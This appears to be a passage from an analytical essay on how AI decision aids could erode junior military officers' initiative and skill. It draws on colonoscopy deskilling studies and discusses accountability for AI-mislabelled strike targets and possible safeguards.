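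An article from National Defense University argues that the US military worries too much about micromanagement. It says this worry made senior leaders reluctant to impose successful tactics on brigade commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan, so good methods did not spread. That is a serious drawback of restraint, but a general can order every brigade to adopt a proven method without making a captain's decisions, such as which road to take.

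Until now, lack of time has limited how much generals could interfere. One person spending two hours on each of the roughly 1,000 strikes on the first day of the Iran war would have needed 83 days without sleep. AI could loosen this limit by monitoring every feed at once and alerting a general whenever a unit departs from the plan. A thesis by Major Salvatore Corrado, which the U.S. Army summarizes in a reading list on AI and mission command, describes how those watching the data might feel compelled to step in when a tactical commander's initiative differs slightly from what superiors expect.

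AI could also remove some reasons to interfere. During Anaconda, people on distant staffs kept contacting the headquarters in Afghanistan, some to get details for their own generals' morning briefings. Software with access to the reports could answer most of these questions without disturbing anyone in the fight.

### How juniors lose practice

A loss of initiative can reinforce itself. A captain whose superiors make the hard decisions gets less practice, so the captain's next independent decision is more likely to be poor. The superiors then trust the captain less and ask to approve more decisions. Soon the captain seeks approval before they ask, which several of Singer's interviewees called the "Mother, may I?" syndrome. Boone similarly writes that interference from above creates resentment and dependency.

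A former drone squadron commander told Singer that a general watching four large screens may know more than the lieutenant on the ground, and may rescue the operation by intervening. But the commander warned that the lieutenant could learn from this that the people in the rear are smarter, and twenty years later have to make the general's decisions without enough experience of making decisions.

Officers can get into the habit of asking for permission even without a network. Kaplinsky retells a story from the 1973 war about an Israeli tank commander on the Golan Heights. Syrian jets had attacked and he was already under fire, but he asked whether he could drive on the paved road, because peacetime rules forbade it. He presumably knew how to fight his tank, but he was still following a habit that made no sense in war. An officer can therefore become unwilling to make decisions even if he still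 has the skill.

The earlier model of the company and its reserve gives a rough idea of how much harm lack of practice could do. With a link that worked 70 percent of the time, the average loss was about 16 if the company took over fully whenever the link failed. If lack of practice raises the company's loss in an emergency from 35 to 60, the average rises to about 24, which removes two-fifths of the advantage over leaving every decision to the company. The model's numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

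As the company gets worse, headquarters looks better by comparison, and its staff may wrongly conclude that they were right to take over.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, apply this worry to AI. The Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz used *coup d'œil* to mean a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated independent judgment. An officer who routinely accepts a recommended plan misses that practice, even if every recommendation is good.

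This account of how intuition develops is plausible, but Clausewitz can't tell us how much practice an officer needs or how fast the ability fades. In peacetime, most officers make no combat decisions and get their practice in exercises. AI reduces that practice only if officers use it during exercises to avoid thinking. It could also give them more practice by playing an enemy who adapts to each move.

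According to Laird (2026) in *Who Really Commands?*, the defense writer Murielle Delaporte thinks AI could either strengthen or weaken junior leaders' initiative. A section leader who can question a database as easily as a colleague may act sooner when the commander is out of reach. But Delaporte expects mission command to wither if instructors consistently reward officers for following the machine.

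### Measured losses of skill

No published military study appears to have measured whether using AI makes officers worse at deciding without it. The U.S. Army's reading list includes thirteen papers, mostly from Air Force schools, under the question of how AI improves or degrades disciplined initiative. According to the list's summaries, the papers discuss the risks and benefits but don't test any officers before and after they use AI.

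The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study in Poland examined procedures that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of about a fifth. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this fall as a warning sign rather than proof, because a comparison of two periods can't rule out other changes between them.

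A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
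| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences such as the patients' ages, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore disappear once people work alone again.

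But the trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points for either group, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors would also normally have improved during the roughly 17 months between their first and last periods, which could have hidden some damage.

These results carry over best to analysts who check the boxes that Maven draws around possible targets, since they, like doctors doing colonoscopies, search images for things the software may miss. A company commander's work is less similar, because commanders must judge an enemy's purpose, often with no clear answer afterward, and they make such decisions far less often than a doctor does a colonoscopy. Open-ended diagnosis would be a closer comparison, but none of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review measures loss of skill in that kind of work.

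The difference between Poland and Norway still matters for armies. If skill returns only after people have worked alone for a while, it will return too late for a captain whose link fails in the middle of an attack.

An army could test this fairly cheaply. It could give a planning assistant to half of a group of company commanders for six months and none to the other half. Both halves would then fight the same exercises without the assistant or contact with headquarters. Evaluators who didn't know who had used the software would judge the decisions. The army could test some officers while they still used the assistant elsewhere, and others a few months after they stopped, to see whether any decline in their decisions lasts.

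### Who answers, and who may refuse

Suppose a family is in a farmhouse near the wood, and the division's software mislabels the house as the enemy battery's command post. An analyst accepts the label, the division commander approves a strike, and a lieutenant in a rocket unit receives coordinates and a time to fire.

The division commander answers first, because the U.S. Army holds that a commander who delegates authority keeps the responsibility. But other people also shaped the decision. Someone may have let a record go out of date, and someone chose how confident the software must be before it labels a building. That threshold is a judgment about acceptable risk to civilians, and an engineer may have made it months earlier. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn about such choices, which they call "delegated infopolitik". When a system's design hides political decisions, commanders can't see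 them, and nobody clearly answers for them.

The lieutenant's position is harder, because soldiers must refuse a plainly unlawful order, but the coordinates of a school look just like the coordinates of a gun. The duty to refuse protects few people if soldiers can't learn what the target is. In another thesis on the U.S. Army's list, Dash Dalrymple worries that delegating decisions to AI removes human subordinates who could refuse an unethical order. An army could also lose this safeguard by keeping those subordinates but telling them too little to recognize such an order.

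Captain Nathanial Catt proposes software that lets subordinates ask why it reached a conclusion. The explanation helps if it contains something subordinates can check. A fluent explanation based on an outdated record could make a wrong target more convincing. The lieutenant would probably gain more from a few facts, such as what the target is supposed to be, the date of the newest image and the name of the officer who approved the strike.

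The captain whose company faces the farmhouse has better grounds for refusing, because the captain may see something headquarters doesn't know about, such as children playing in the yard. An army could let anyone with a direct view halt a strike, and require a named superior to take responsibility for overriding the halt. Some halts would be mistakes and a few targets would escape, so the rule would suit a farmhouse better than a missile launcher about to fire.

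Making responsibility clearer can also centralize decisions. The four-star general in Singer's account said he would have to answer for a failed strike, so he wanted to control it himself. If an army punishes generals for every mistake a captain makes, they have good reason to make the captain's decisions themselves. Spreading responsibility across a large staff doesn't solve this. Captain Esther Yoon argues in a paper on the same list that spreading responsibility makes individuals more averse to risk and discourages independent action. It would be fairer to judge generals on whether they gave clear limits, trained the captain and corrected known faults in the software, and to judge the captain on what a reasonable officer could have known.

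### Weighing the safeguards

**Limits on live video.** The simplest safeguard is to stop sending a company's video to people who have no role in its fight. This would have spared the staff in Afghanistan many interruptions during Anaconda. But a strict limit would also keep the video from a superior who could spot a danger, or an outside analyst who might recognize a school. Armies could instead let more people watch but allow only the next commander up to give orders. They could also record each time someone higher bypasses that commander, which would at least show how common tactical generals are.

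The threat of enemy attack may also restrain senior commanders. CEPA argues that the radio traffic from constant supervision helps an enemy find command posts, so commanders who lead by intent and transmit little are more likely to survive. Someone who watches silently avoids this risk only if the video reaches them without revealing their location.

**Exercises without the network.** Boone wants large exercises in which the enemy has cut the command links, and Delaporte wants officers who are good with a language model to stay equally good with a map and compass. This is the most promising safeguard because it restores the practice that remote control takes away. It also gives superiors a reason to trust their subordinates by showing what they can do alone. The exercises have to be frequent and unannounced, since officers can prepare for an annual test and then forget the skill. They also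 cost money, and Israel's experience before 2006 suggests that training is easy to cut when other needs seem more urgent.

**Recorded reasons.** Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose written accounts of how commanders reached their decisions, and colleagues assigned to challenge the reasoning. Officers who must explain a decision have to form their own view, and the accounts give investigators something to examine later. But if officers must explain only rejections, accepting the machine's advice becomes easier than rejecting it. If they must also explain acceptances, spending two minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, and tired officers would soon copy the same sentence. A headquarters could ask for full reasons in a random sample of cases and in every case where the harm could be grave. The records should go to trainers and investigators first, because a general who read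 them every evening would be using them to supervise the officers.

Milley's own remedy was for leaders to accept some failure, which Nextgov notes is easier said than done. Officers learn what an army values by watching whom it promotes. If every promoted captain followed the software and never surprised a superior, the others will do the same regardless of the manual. Rewarding boldness alone would repeat the mistakes Prussian commanders made in 1870. Promotion boards would do better to study how candidates reasoned in exercises where their orders no longer fit the situation, including exercises they lost.

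Announcements alone are unlikely to change officers' behavior much. Kaplinsky recalls that during the Lebanon war, the chief of staff kept telling his officers that they were at war and had to think differently, and one division wrote the word "war" on its wall. But the army still held its usual meetings, issued the same kinds of orders and at first did not call up the reserves, so its officers went on behaving as they had for the previous six years.
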